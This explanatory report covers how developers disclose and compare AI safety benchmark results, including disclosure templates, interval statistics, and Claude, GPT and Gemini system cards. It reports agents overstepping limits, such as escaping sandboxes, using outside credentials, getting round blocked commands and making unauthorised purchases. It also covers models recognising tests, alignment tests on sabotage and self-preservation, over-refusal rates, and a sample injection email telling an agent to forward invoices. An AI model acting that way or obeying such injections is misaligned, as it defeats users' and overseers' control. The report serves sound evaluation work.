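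An outside evaluator must also control which results become public. Chatbot Arena was an independent test with independent voters, but developers could still choose which version's score the public saw. Before testing begins, the developer and the outside evaluator should therefore agree on who will publish the results and what happens if the developer withdraws the model.

For most developers, the best approach is to fix a list of benchmarks before testing and publish every result on it. This removes most of the opportunity to select favourable results and requires little extra testing. The list should include a small core of benchmarks that stays the same over time, and it should cover each behaviour that matters for the model's intended use, including over-refusal. A developer making strong claims about safety should also let an outsider choose a few additional tests, because the developer's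 own list can still leave out the model's weakest area.

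## Writing up each result

A developer has to describe each result it publishes in enough detail for a reader to interpret it. Leaving out one detail about a test can hide a real difference between models. For example, OpenAI's report on its o3 model included the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems in laboratory work. Both o3 and an older model, o1, scored 59%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that OpenAI had used an easy version of the test, in which a model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which makes the test, later ran a harder version in which a model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI's report stated which version it used but did not warn that it might not separate the two models.

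### What a reader needs to know

| Field | What to state |
|---|---|
| Claim | The behaviour and setting that the score is evidence about, and a result that would have contradicted the claim |
| Items | The benchmark's name and version, any changes to it, where the items came from, and one example |
| Model | The exact version and reasoning setting |
| Safeguards | Which filters and other protections were active |
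| Harness | The software, system prompt, tools, and limits on length or steps |
| Judge | Who or what decided whether a response was safe, and how often people agreed |
| Amount of testing | The number of items, attempts at each item and unusable outputs |
| Result | The score, which direction is safer, and a 95% interval |
| Comparison | Other models tested in the same way, or another reference point |
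| Known flaws | Faulty items, possible training on the test, and conditions that the test leaves out |
| Other tests | Every other safety benchmark run on the model, with the results or a reason for withholding them |

It takes only a few words to say whether a higher score is better. Li and colleagues' twelve-model study does not define AgentDojo's security value, so readers can't tell whether a higher value means a safer model.

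The interval needs care when a tester runs each item several times, because repeated attempts at one item tend to have the same outcome. With n items, k attempts at each, a failure rate of p and a correlation of r between attempts at the same item,

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/(nk)) × √(1 + (k − 1)r).

Suppose a tester makes five attack attempts on each of 400 items, and 8% of the 2,000 attempts succeed. If the tester treats the attempts as independent, the 95% interval is 6.8% to 9.2%. If attempts at the same item have a correlation of 0.5, the interval is 5.9% to 10.1%. A report that gives only the total number of attempts therefore makes the result look more precise than it is.

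### Templates for reporting

Several groups have published templates for this information. The most detailed is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers benchmarks that test whether a model has knowledge or skills useful for chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

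- the threat that the test is relevant to, with an example item;
- how the test was built and scored;
- elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and settings used to draw out the model's best performance;
- the results, with their uncertainty;
- a baseline for comparison, preferably the performance of human experts;
- what the developer concluded, and what results would have changed its mind.

Fewer than 28 criteria usually apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as the separate sets for human and automated graders. If a detail could help an attacker, the developer can leave it out of the public report, show it to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body.

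McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend STREAM to other subjects. Most of it would carry over to a test of refusals or prompt injections, but the human baseline often wouldn't. Experts' scores help show whether a model knows a dangerous amount of virology. It is less clear how an office worker's score on a prompt injection test would help, so an earlier model or a model with no safeguards would be a better comparison.

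*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists six things to report about the circumstances of a test: who the evaluators are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. The evaluators should also give their justifications, assumptions and limitations. This information matters because an evaluator with one week and no access to the model's internals may miss problems that one with more time and access would find.

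Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced models, published between October 2023 and February 2025, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for what was evaluated, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the selection and payment of evaluators. Only three reports gave any details on selection, payment or conflicts of interest, and these mostly concerned people hired to provide a human baseline. None said when its findings would go out of date, for instance after the model was trained further.

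Sokol and colleagues' 2025 format, BenchmarkCards, describes the benchmark itself. Reuel and colleagues explain that a card records how a benchmark was built, where its data came from, how scoring works and what its limitations are. A model developer can link to the card instead of repeating this information, but has to mention any changes it made to the test.

Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards combine benchmark cards with published scores and information about models. Software fills in the cards because developers have rarely kept up with forms that must be completed by hand. For each score, the cards show whether the settings needed to repeat the test are available, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports differ. They also label each score precisely. A result for "MATH", for example, might be labelled as accuracy on MATH-500, a particular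 version of that mathematics test.

The software found at least one basic setting missing from 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The most common gaps were the limit on response length and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. Some of these gaps may exist because the software relies partly on leaderboards and could miss a setting that a developer published elsewhere.

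The study's median of 10.7% for the completeness of benchmarks' documentation is also easy to misread. It is low mainly because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching benchmark card in the system. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card were 93% complete and those without were 11% complete. The makers of the benchmarks without cards may well have documented them in papers.

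Li and colleagues propose a minimum standard for safety benchmarks for agents. It has eight items:

- the threat, and how much authority the agent has;
- how realistic the environment is;
- a metric that combines safety with usefulness;
- the rate of over-refusal;
- harm scores weighted by severity;
- the variation between runs, with 95% intervals;
- how people checked any language-model judge;
- the correlation with general capability.

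Existing benchmarks are far from meeting it. Of the 40 that they reviewed, 24 measure only safety, one explicitly measures over-refusal and two weight harms by severity. In their comparison of 45 benchmarks and related resources, 26 entries lack the number of tasks or the number of tools. (This count may overstate the problem, since a tool count makes little sense for a test like R-Judge, where models only read records.)

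No template covers every field that a reader needs:

| Template | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| STREAM | Subjects other than chemistry and biology, other kinds of test such as experiments with human users, and a list of the other benchmarks run |
| Audit Cards | Technical details specific to benchmarks, for which it refers readers to other guides |
| BenchmarkCards | Anything about a particular model or test run |
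| Evaluation Cards | Decisions made before and during testing, and whether a score is good enough for a given use |
| Li and colleagues' standard | The exact model version, the direction of the score and the other benchmarks run |

A developer can cover most of this in one document that follows STREAM's structure for each result, links to a benchmark card, and includes a list of all the safety benchmarks the developer ran. If an outsider did the testing, the document can also include the Audit Cards items on access and payment.

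### How model reports compare with STREAM

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess three model reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They checked every chemical and biological benchmark in each report. For most tests, two people judged each criterion separately and brought in a third to settle disagreements. The team then sent its assessments to the companies for comment.

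Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight were met fully. Reports usually met far fewer criteria for any single test. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risks. The Claude report's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and the Gemini report's was 5 of 19.

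Seven criteria went unmet in all three reports. These are the most important:

- **An example item.** Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers couldn't tell whether it required simple recall or difficult reasoning. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the dangerous details removed.
- **Full details of elicitation.** Without these, readers can't judge whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or poor prompting.
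- **The results that would have changed the conclusion.** Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but did not say what combination of results would have led to a higher risk rating. Reed and colleagues propose that developers publish an indicative set of such results in advance, without having to treat it as binding.

The developers could have filled many of the other gaps by copying one another. All three used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the opposite. Adding experts' scores changed the picture for Gemini considerably. Google DeepMind had compared it only with earlier Gemini models, but on three of six tests it did better than the experts, and on the other three it may have matched them. (For the virology test, the comparison is unfair to the experts, who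 took the harder version.)

Reed and colleagues picked three reports with unusually detailed documentation, so this comparison shows what was missing from some of the best reports of the time. The companies wrote the reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison can't show that they ignored it. All three assessors helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that other people could reasonably disagree with some of their judgements. They have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time, so current reports may not have the same gaps.

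Documentation for open-weight models, which anybody can download, is often much thinner. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most downloaded models on the website Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. But these fields often contained only general warnings, for instance that the model may generate harmful content, and described no tests. More popular models didn't have better documentation.

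### Results with and without safeguards

A low rate of harmful responses can mean that a model knows little that is dangerous, or that its safeguards stop it from sharing what it knows. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should therefore test models before and after adding safeguards. The first test shows how much harm is possible if someone gets past the safeguards, and the second shows how well the safeguards work.

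They illustrated this with two tests on four models, all now outdated. One test was WMDP-Chem, a set of questions on chemistry relevant to weapons. The other used the same questions, rewritten as realistic requests for help with a chemical weapon.

| Model | Correct answers on WMDP-Chem | Dangerous requests that the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
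| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Telling these three models apart requires both compliance and knowledge scores. o1 complied about as often as Gemini 1.5 Pro but knew considerably more chemistry, so a successful jailbreak of o1 would be more useful to an attacker. GPT-4o knew about as much as o1 but complied far more often.

Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they substituted WMDP questions, which are too harmless to trigger a refusal. They counted a model as highly capable above 60% and as too compliant above 20%, and they stress that both thresholds are arbitrary. If the 60% threshold had been 50%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would also have counted as highly capable. The example shows why both scores are useful, but it isn't a safety assessment of the four models.

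The phrase "before safeguards" also needs a definition. A developer can switch off a separate filter, but safety training changes the model itself, so removing its effects may require a different version. Bowen and colleagues criticise Anthropic for reporting results from "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly explaining what these were. For each result, the developer should name the protections that were active and say whether customers get the tested version.

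Which of the two results matters more depends on who can remove the safeguards. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filter, so the result without the filter matters more for such a model. The email company, which would use a hosted model behind a filter, needs both results.

### A complete write-up of a poor test

A developer can fill in every field of any of these templates and still have run a bad test. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a high completeness score as evidence of good testing, which would be a form of safetywashing. They try to discourage this by giving no grades and setting no pass mark, but they admit that they can't fully prevent it.

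Under the other templates' scoring rules, a weak evaluation can also score well. With Audit Cards, a report gets full marks for the item on review if it states that nobody reviewed the work and justifies this. STREAM also assesses only the quality of reporting. The email company would still learn very little about injections from a perfectly documented test of direct harmful requests.

Readers can't check most of what a developer discloses either. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that other industries deal with false disclosures through formal scrutiny and sometimes the courts. They also note that thorough reporting takes time that a small team might otherwise spend on testing.

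These are good reasons not to treat a completeness score as a measure of safety, but full reporting is still useful. Reed and colleagues could explain the tie between o3 and o1 because OpenAI had disclosed that it used the single-answer version. If OpenAI had published only the two scores, outsiders could not have known that the test version might be responsible. Detailed reporting makes it easier to find a bad test, if someone reads the report critically.

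Third parties can use STREAM to score reports, giving partial credit for a minimum of information and full credit for more. A score gives developers a reason to fill the gaps, but they can also advertise it. One compromise is to publish the list of missing fields without a total score.

### What official texts require

Official texts say more about disclosure than about which benchmarks to use:

| Text | Status | Choice of benchmarks | Disclosure |
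|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's guidance on automated benchmark evaluations | Voluntary; draft of January 2026 | Advises evaluators to set objectives first and choose benchmarks that fit them | Advises on analysing and reporting results |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary; published on July 10, 2025 as a way to show compliance with the EU AI Act | Calls for state-of-the-art evaluations of the most serious risks, but prescribes no list of benchmarks | Detailed reports go to the EU's AI Office; the public may get only a summary |
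| California's SB 53 | Law, in force since January 1, 2026 | None prescribed | Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of outside evaluators |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, taking effect on January 1, 2027 | None prescribed | Large developers must publish how they manage the most severe risks |

These rules cover relatively few models. The EU AI Act's duties on serious risks apply mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and California's law to those trained with more than 10²⁶.

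AI disclosure laws also concentrate on catastrophes such as attacks with biological weapons. A developer could comply with California's law without publishing anything on over-refusal or on most prompt injections. A summary of results can also omit the test items, the judge and the uncertainty interval, so a developer could comply and still report a score that readers can't interpret.

Earlier rules had similar gaps. Staufer and colleagues reviewed 21 laws, standards and company policies that existed by early 2025. Only two called for evaluators to report their access and resources, and only eight called for information on matters such as conflicts of interest.

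### A complete entry and a poor one

Suppose that a developer has tested K2, its new model for office work, and the previous version, K1. The models, the benchmark and the results are invented. A complete entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With the tools below, no filter and no human approval, K2 carries out instructions hidden in emails less often than K1. The developer decided in advance to drop this claim if the 95% interval for the difference included zero. |
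| Items | InboxTest 1.2, unchanged. Its 400 cases pair 40 office tasks with 10 attacks, which security researchers wrote in 2025. In one case, the user asks for a summary of new messages, and a message tells the agent to forward all invoices to an outside address. |
| Models | K2, version of August 3, 2026, and K1, version of November 10, 2025, both at medium reasoning effort. |
| Safeguards | Both models have had safety training. The developer ran each model with its injection filter off and again with it on. |
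| Harness | The agent can read, search and send email, and has up to 30 steps. The system prompt and code are in the appendix. |
| Judge | A program checks whether the attacker's goal was met. Two employees read 200 runs and found two successful attacks that it had missed, one for each model. |
| Amount of testing | Five attempts at each case, or 2,000 for each model and filter setting. Six K2 runs without the filter crashed and count as failed attacks. Counting them as successes would raise K2's rate from 8.0% to 8.3%. |
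| Attack success rate without the filter (lower is safer) | K2 8.0% (95% interval 5.9 to 10.1); K1 14.0% (11.4 to 16.6). Difference: 6.0 points (2.7 to 9.3). |
| Attack success rate with the filter (lower is safer) | K2 3.0% (1.7 to 4.3); K1 5.0% (3.3 to 6.7). Difference: 2.0 points (−0.1 to 4.1). |
| Cases with at least one successful attack in five, without the filter | K2 17.0%; K1 28.5%. |
| Ordinary tasks completed with no attack or filter | K2 71%; K1 78%. |
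| Known flaws | All emails are in English, and the attacks are fixed. In a separate test without the filter, attacks adapted to each model succeeded in 31 of 100 cases for K2 and 34 of 100 for K1. |
| Other tests | The developer ran eight safety benchmarks, all chosen in advance, and the appendix has every result. K2 did worse than K1 on one of them: it refused 19% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 12%. |
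| Tester | The developer's own staff, with no outside check. |

The entry supports the claim, but it also shows how limited the improvement is. K2 has no clear advantage against adapted attacks. It also completes fewer ordinary tasks, so its attack success rate may be lower partly because it fails more often at the attacker's task too.

Now suppose the developer publishes only this sentence: "K2 resists 97% of prompt injections, up from 86% for K1." Both numbers are accurate and come from the same test, but the 97% is K2's result with the filter and the 86% is K1's without it. Readers could conclude that successful attacks fell by 11 points, from 14% to 3%. The actual fall was 6 points without the filter and 2 points with it, and the 2-point fall could be due to chance. A customer who already runs K1 behind the filter might therefore gain very little protection from switching to K2.

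The sentence also leaves out how often the attacks succeed when someone adapts them to the model or tries five times, the drop in ordinary tasks completed, and the rise in over-refusal. It doesn't name the benchmark, so a reader couldn't find these problems by rerunning the test. Adding that only K2 had the filter would correct the most misleading part, but a customer would still need the rest of the entry to decide whether to switch.

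## Comparing models from different developers' reports

K1 and K2 came from one developer, which ran both on the same test. The email company's last two candidates come from different developers, which report results from different tests and settings. Before comparing their published scores, the company has to check that the scores measure the same thing.

### The procedure

1. Find a result in each report for the behaviour that matters, such as ignoring instructions hidden in email.
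2. Check that both results come from the same items, including the version of the benchmark and any subset.
3. Check which version of each model the developer tested, and whether customers get that version.
4. Check which filters and other safeguards were active.
5. Compare the harnesses, including the tools, the reasoning effort and the number of attempts.
6. Compare the judges and what they counted as a failure.
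7. Work out whether the difference exceeds the noise.
8. Write down the narrowest conclusion that the matched results support.

A mismatch in steps 2 to 6 doesn't always rule out a comparison. If one model follows 1% of prompt injections and another follows 40%, a slightly different limit on response length probably can't explain the gap. But a change in wording, judge or reasoning effort can reverse a close result, so the reader needs a specific reason to think a mismatch is harmless.

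Items need particular care when a developer chose them based on its own models' failures. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main test of harmful requests consists of cases that earlier OpenAI models handled badly. Suppose two equally safe models each fail one request in ten, and their failures are unrelated. On a benchmark made up only of the first model's failures, that model would score 0% and the other would score 90%. If the developer later trains on similar cases, the test could instead favour its newest model.

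A model's name may not show which model answered. Anthropic sells one underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 and, with looser safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, as Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it. An outsider who tests Fable with hacking requests may therefore be partly measuring Opus 4.8.

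Reports also change after publication. OpenAI published its report on GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. On September 22 it corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, because it had misconfigured the original run. That day it also updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions. It makes sense to note a report's date next to any score taken from it.

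### Is the difference larger than the noise?

Suppose that two reports pass the first six checks. Model L obeyed 2 of 50 injections (4%) and model M obeyed 6 of 50 (12%). For two rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ items,

standard error of the difference = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

The standard error of the difference is √(0.04 × 0.96/50 + 0.12 × 0.88/50), or 5.4 percentage points. The difference is 8 points, so the 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, runs from roughly −3 to +19. Newcombe's method, which works better with so few failures, gives −3 to +20. M could be much less safe than L, or slightly safer.

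To find out how many items would settle the question, use

items per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the interval will exclude zero if the true rates are p₁ and p₂. For 4% and 12%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.144/0.0064, or about 180 items per model. With 50 items, the power is only about 32%. Smaller differences need far more items because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Telling 4% from 6% takes about 1,860 items per model.

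Two models' results can differ significantly even when their separate intervals overlap, so the overlap check that readers often use is too strict. With 150 items per model, the interval for 4% runs from 0.9% to 7.1% and the interval for 12% runs from 6.8% to 17.2%. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference runs from 1.9 to 14.1 points and excludes zero.

A score of zero failures needs its own rule, because the formula would give it a standard error of zero. If a model has no failures on n independent items, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For example, Anthropic reported no successful injections against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios (The Decoder, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*). Even if the scenarios were independent, the true success rate of attacks could be as high as about 2.3%.

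Repeated attempts add less information than new items. Five attempts at each of 50 items, with a correlation of 0.5, give about as much information as 83 independent items, according to the formula for repeated attempts. The email company would need 108 items with five attempts each to match 180 independent items, and at least 90 items however many attempts it made.

Related items have the same effect. If results on the four variants of each AgentHarm task had a correlation of 0.5, its 440 items would estimate a model's score only as precisely as 176 independent items.

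The company may need fewer items if it can see each model's result on each item. When both models are tested on the same items and tend to fail on the same ones, part of the noise cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, about 100 items would give the same power as 180. The totals from two reports are not enough for this calculation.

Long reports also make it easier to mistake chance differences for real ones. Someone who compares two equally safe models on 20 unrelated tests should expect one of the 95% intervals for the difference in scores to exclude zero by chance. Choosing the test before looking at the scores avoids this problem.

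### Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came out 19 days after OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra. The two reports cover many of the same behaviours, but mostly with tests that each developer designed for itself:

| Behaviour | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Same test? | Supports a comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to harmful requests | Difficult conversations based on real use, scored against OpenAI's policies | Single requests and longer conversations, covering Anthropic's usage policy | No | No |
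| Over-refusal | Legitimate requests on sensitive topics | Benign requests | No | No |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Fixed and multi-turn attacks on the model without its production safeguards | Attacks on the cybersecurity safeguards around the model | No | No |
| Ignoring prompt injections | OpenAI's automated attacks; 1,810 attacks from the company Gray Swan | Several injection tests | Possibly Gray Swan's | Only a provisional one, with the older Opus 5 |
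| Refusing harmful tasks as an agent | Agent conversations based on real use | Malicious requests in coding and computer use | No | No |
| Mental health | Long conversations with simulated users | Tests of user wellbeing | No | No |
| Respecting restrictions | Blocked commands, warnings, decoy targets and office tasks | Sandbox test, with results published alongside Mythos 5.2 | No | No |
| Dangerous capabilities | OpenAI's risk levels, such as "Critical" for cybersecurity | Anthropic's risk levels, such as "CB-1" for known chemical and biological weapons | No | No, because the levels have different definitions |

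Statements about progress don't show how models from different developers compare either. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without production safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model it evaluated. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at avoiding harmful actions as an agent. These findings don't establish that Astra is safer than Opus 5.5, because a model that is less safe than its predecessor can still be safer than an improved rival if the rival's predecessor was much less safe.

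Two published rates can both measure how often an agent oversteps a restriction and still not be comparable. Help Net Security reports that Opus 5.5 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, in 3.3% of more than 1,800 scenarios. OpenAI found that Astra tried to get round a barrier in 19% of runs on its test of respecting warnings. The comparison fails at the second step of the procedure because the tests put the agents in different situations. Anthropic deliberately weakened its sandbox, and in most scenarios the agent could solve the task only by escaping. OpenAI put its agent in ordinary workplaces, where it met obstacles such as "access denied" errors and the stakes were mostly low.

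In OpenAI's other tests of restrictions, Astra never overstepped. When a second model blocked one of its commands, Astra didn't try to get past the block, and it didn't attack the decoy targets that OpenAI had planted around some very hard hacking problems. Its rate of overstepping was therefore 0% or 19% depending on the test items, and the 3.3% for Opus 5.5 lies between the two.

Comparisons within one developer's test are much more reliable. In the sandbox test, Mythos 5.2 escaped in 3.1% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but the 0.2-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could easily be, since the margin of error is about 1.1 points for 1,800 independent scenarios. Even the large gap calls for some caution, because Mythos 5.2 was more likely than any other recent Claude model to suspect that it was being tested.

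Safeguards can also affect comparisons within one report. OpenAI gave its agents office tasks that could end in unauthorised purchases, leaked data or similar outcomes. Without instructions on when to ask the user for approval, Sol caused such outcomes in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With those instructions, which users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, so Astra's lead shrank from 15.4 percentage points to 5.0. A reader comparing another developer's agent with Astra has to know which pair of figures to use.

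Both developers have already published newer reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on November 17, a week after Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it saw "regressions in jailbreak resistance", after which it adjusted how the models respond to high-risk requests. A favourable jailbreak result for GPT-6 Astra therefore can't be carried over to GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

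### A prompt injection test with results for both developers

Gray Swan collects successful attacks from public contests and uses them to test agents. OpenAI reports that Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in 8.5% of scenarios when the attacker had 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

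Both results cover the same behaviour and number of attempts, but they are based on the same items only if Gray Swan used the same attacks for both developers. OpenAI's result is based on 1,810 attacks from contests held between January and April 2026. For the Claude result, readers can check Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. If Gray Swan added or dropped attacks between the two tests, the gap could reflect that change.

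The model version is a smaller problem. Opus 5.5 has since replaced Opus 5, but Anthropic found that the newer model did about as well as its predecessor or better on every injection test in its report. OpenAI's result is for a version of Astra with its safeguards on. If Anthropic tested Opus 5 with fewer safeguards, the difference would favour Astra, so it couldn't explain why Opus 5 did better.

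The noise is hard to judge from the published numbers. Many of the 1,810 attacks pursue the same goals, and OpenAI's figure is an average across those goals, so the attacks can't be treated as independent items. A cautious approach is to treat each goal as one item. The confidence interval for the 6.5-point gap would then exclude zero if there were at least about 90 unrelated goals. With 50, the gap could be due to chance.

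If both models faced the same attacks, and the attacks covered enough different goals, we can at least conclude that Gray Swan's attackers succeeded less often against Opus 5 than against GPT-6 Astra. That would give the email company a reason to include Anthropic's current model in its own test. The result doesn't measure over-refusal or how the models handle harmful requests, and the attacks covered coding and computer use as well as the kind of tools an email agent has.

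If the company relied on OpenAI's internal injection test, it could underestimate how often attacks succeed. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in that test, which means attackers succeeded 0.21% of the time rather than 8.5%. Part of the difference arises because OpenAI's test counts single attempts. With 15 attempts, a 0.21% success rate per attempt could produce at least one success in up to 3.1% of cases. The rest of the difference most likely comes from harder attacks or different scenarios.

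### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Anthropic and OpenAI tried a more direct solution in June and early July 2025. Anthropic ran some of its strongest internal alignment tests on OpenAI's leading public models, and OpenAI ran its own tests on Anthropic's. They published their findings on the same day in August. Anthropic argued that companies do much of this work privately and publish it late or never, which leaves blind spots. OpenAI (2025) described the exercise as a pilot and wanted to test each company's models in new and difficult scenarios.

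The tests used simulated situations to look for cooperation with misuse, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), sabotage and attempts at self-preservation. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model appeared seriously misaligned. It also reports that OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, but that three other OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, were more willing to help with misuse, for instance by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. The results therefore do not support the claim that either company's models were safer as a group.

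In OpenAI's half, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions on a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. The ranking depends on how a reader weighs a wrong answer against no answer, and the same problem arises with over-refusal.

Both companies were careful about what the exercise could establish. Anthropic called the science of alignment evaluations "new and far from mature". OpenAI said it was not aiming for an exact comparison, because each company had different access to the other's models and knew its own much better. The companies also relaxed some safeguards around their models for the tests, so the results don't describe what customers would have experienced.

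When companies exchange tests, and one company runs the same items on both sets of models with one judge, steps 2 and 6 of the procedure are much easier to satisfy. But a company that has spent months adjusting its tests to its own models may find its own models' weaknesses more reliably than a rival's, or may already have trained those weaknesses away. If both companies run tests, readers can detect this bias only by comparing the two sets of results on the same behaviour.

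These findings are now out of date. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 when it published them, and both companies have replaced their models several times since. To compare current models, readers can look for outside organisations that have tested both developers' systems.

### Common tests run by outsiders

An outside evaluator can give every model the same items, harness and judge, and has no model of its own to favour. MLCommons, an industry consortium, launched AILuminate for this purpose in December 2024. It tests chatbots with thousands of prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, hate and self-harm, and a set of language models judges the responses. MLCommons publishes some prompts for practice but keeps the official ones secret.

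Instead of a percentage, a system receives one of five grades. "Excellent" requires fewer than 0.1% unsafe responses. MLCommons sets the other four by comparison with a reference built from small open models:

| Grade | Unsafe responses compared with the reference |
|---|---|
| Very good | Less than half as many |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times as many |
| Fair | Between one and a half and three times as many |
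| Poor | More than three times as many |

The grades make readers less likely to overinterpret tiny differences, but they also hide some large ones. If the reference gives unsafe responses to 4% of prompts, "Good" runs from 2% to 6%, so a system at 2.1% and another at 5.9% get the same grade. A third at 6.1% gets a lower grade than the second, although a gap of 0.2 percentage points could be due to chance even with 12,000 prompts per system. AILuminate is therefore better suited to eliminating weak candidates than to choosing between two good ones.

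A shared test also can't compare models on a behaviour it doesn't measure. AILuminate's original version sends single prompts to a chatbot, so for the email company's candidates it would satisfy steps 2, 5 and 6 but fail step 1.

Government institutes can test agents in more depth. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested models from both developers before release. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra report has sections on the institute's tests of alignment and of how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. Help Net Security lists the institute, METR and Frontier Design among the outside testers of the model behind Mythos 5.2.

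Even when the same institute tests two models, the tests may differ. The institute can examine one model for sabotage and another for hacking, and it may have more time or deeper access with one than with the other. If each developer then describes the findings in its own report, readers still have to compare two separate documents. The institute's work supports a ranking only where it has run the same tasks on both models with similar access and published the results side by side.

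Results from testing before release may also not apply to the released model, because the tested version can differ from it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, gives the example of METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, for which Anthropic gave METR an early version of the underlying model that was stronger at AI research than the one it released. An early version could also be less safe than the released model, if the developer adds safety training afterwards, or safer, if later training weakens its safeguards. Outside testers can reduce the doubt by rerunning a sample of their items on the released model.

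The most useful common test for the email company may be one it runs itself. It can put both candidates behind its own filter, give them the same tools and send each about 180 varied emails containing injections. This would cover steps 1 to 6, and the test would be large enough to distinguish a rate of 4% from one of 12%.
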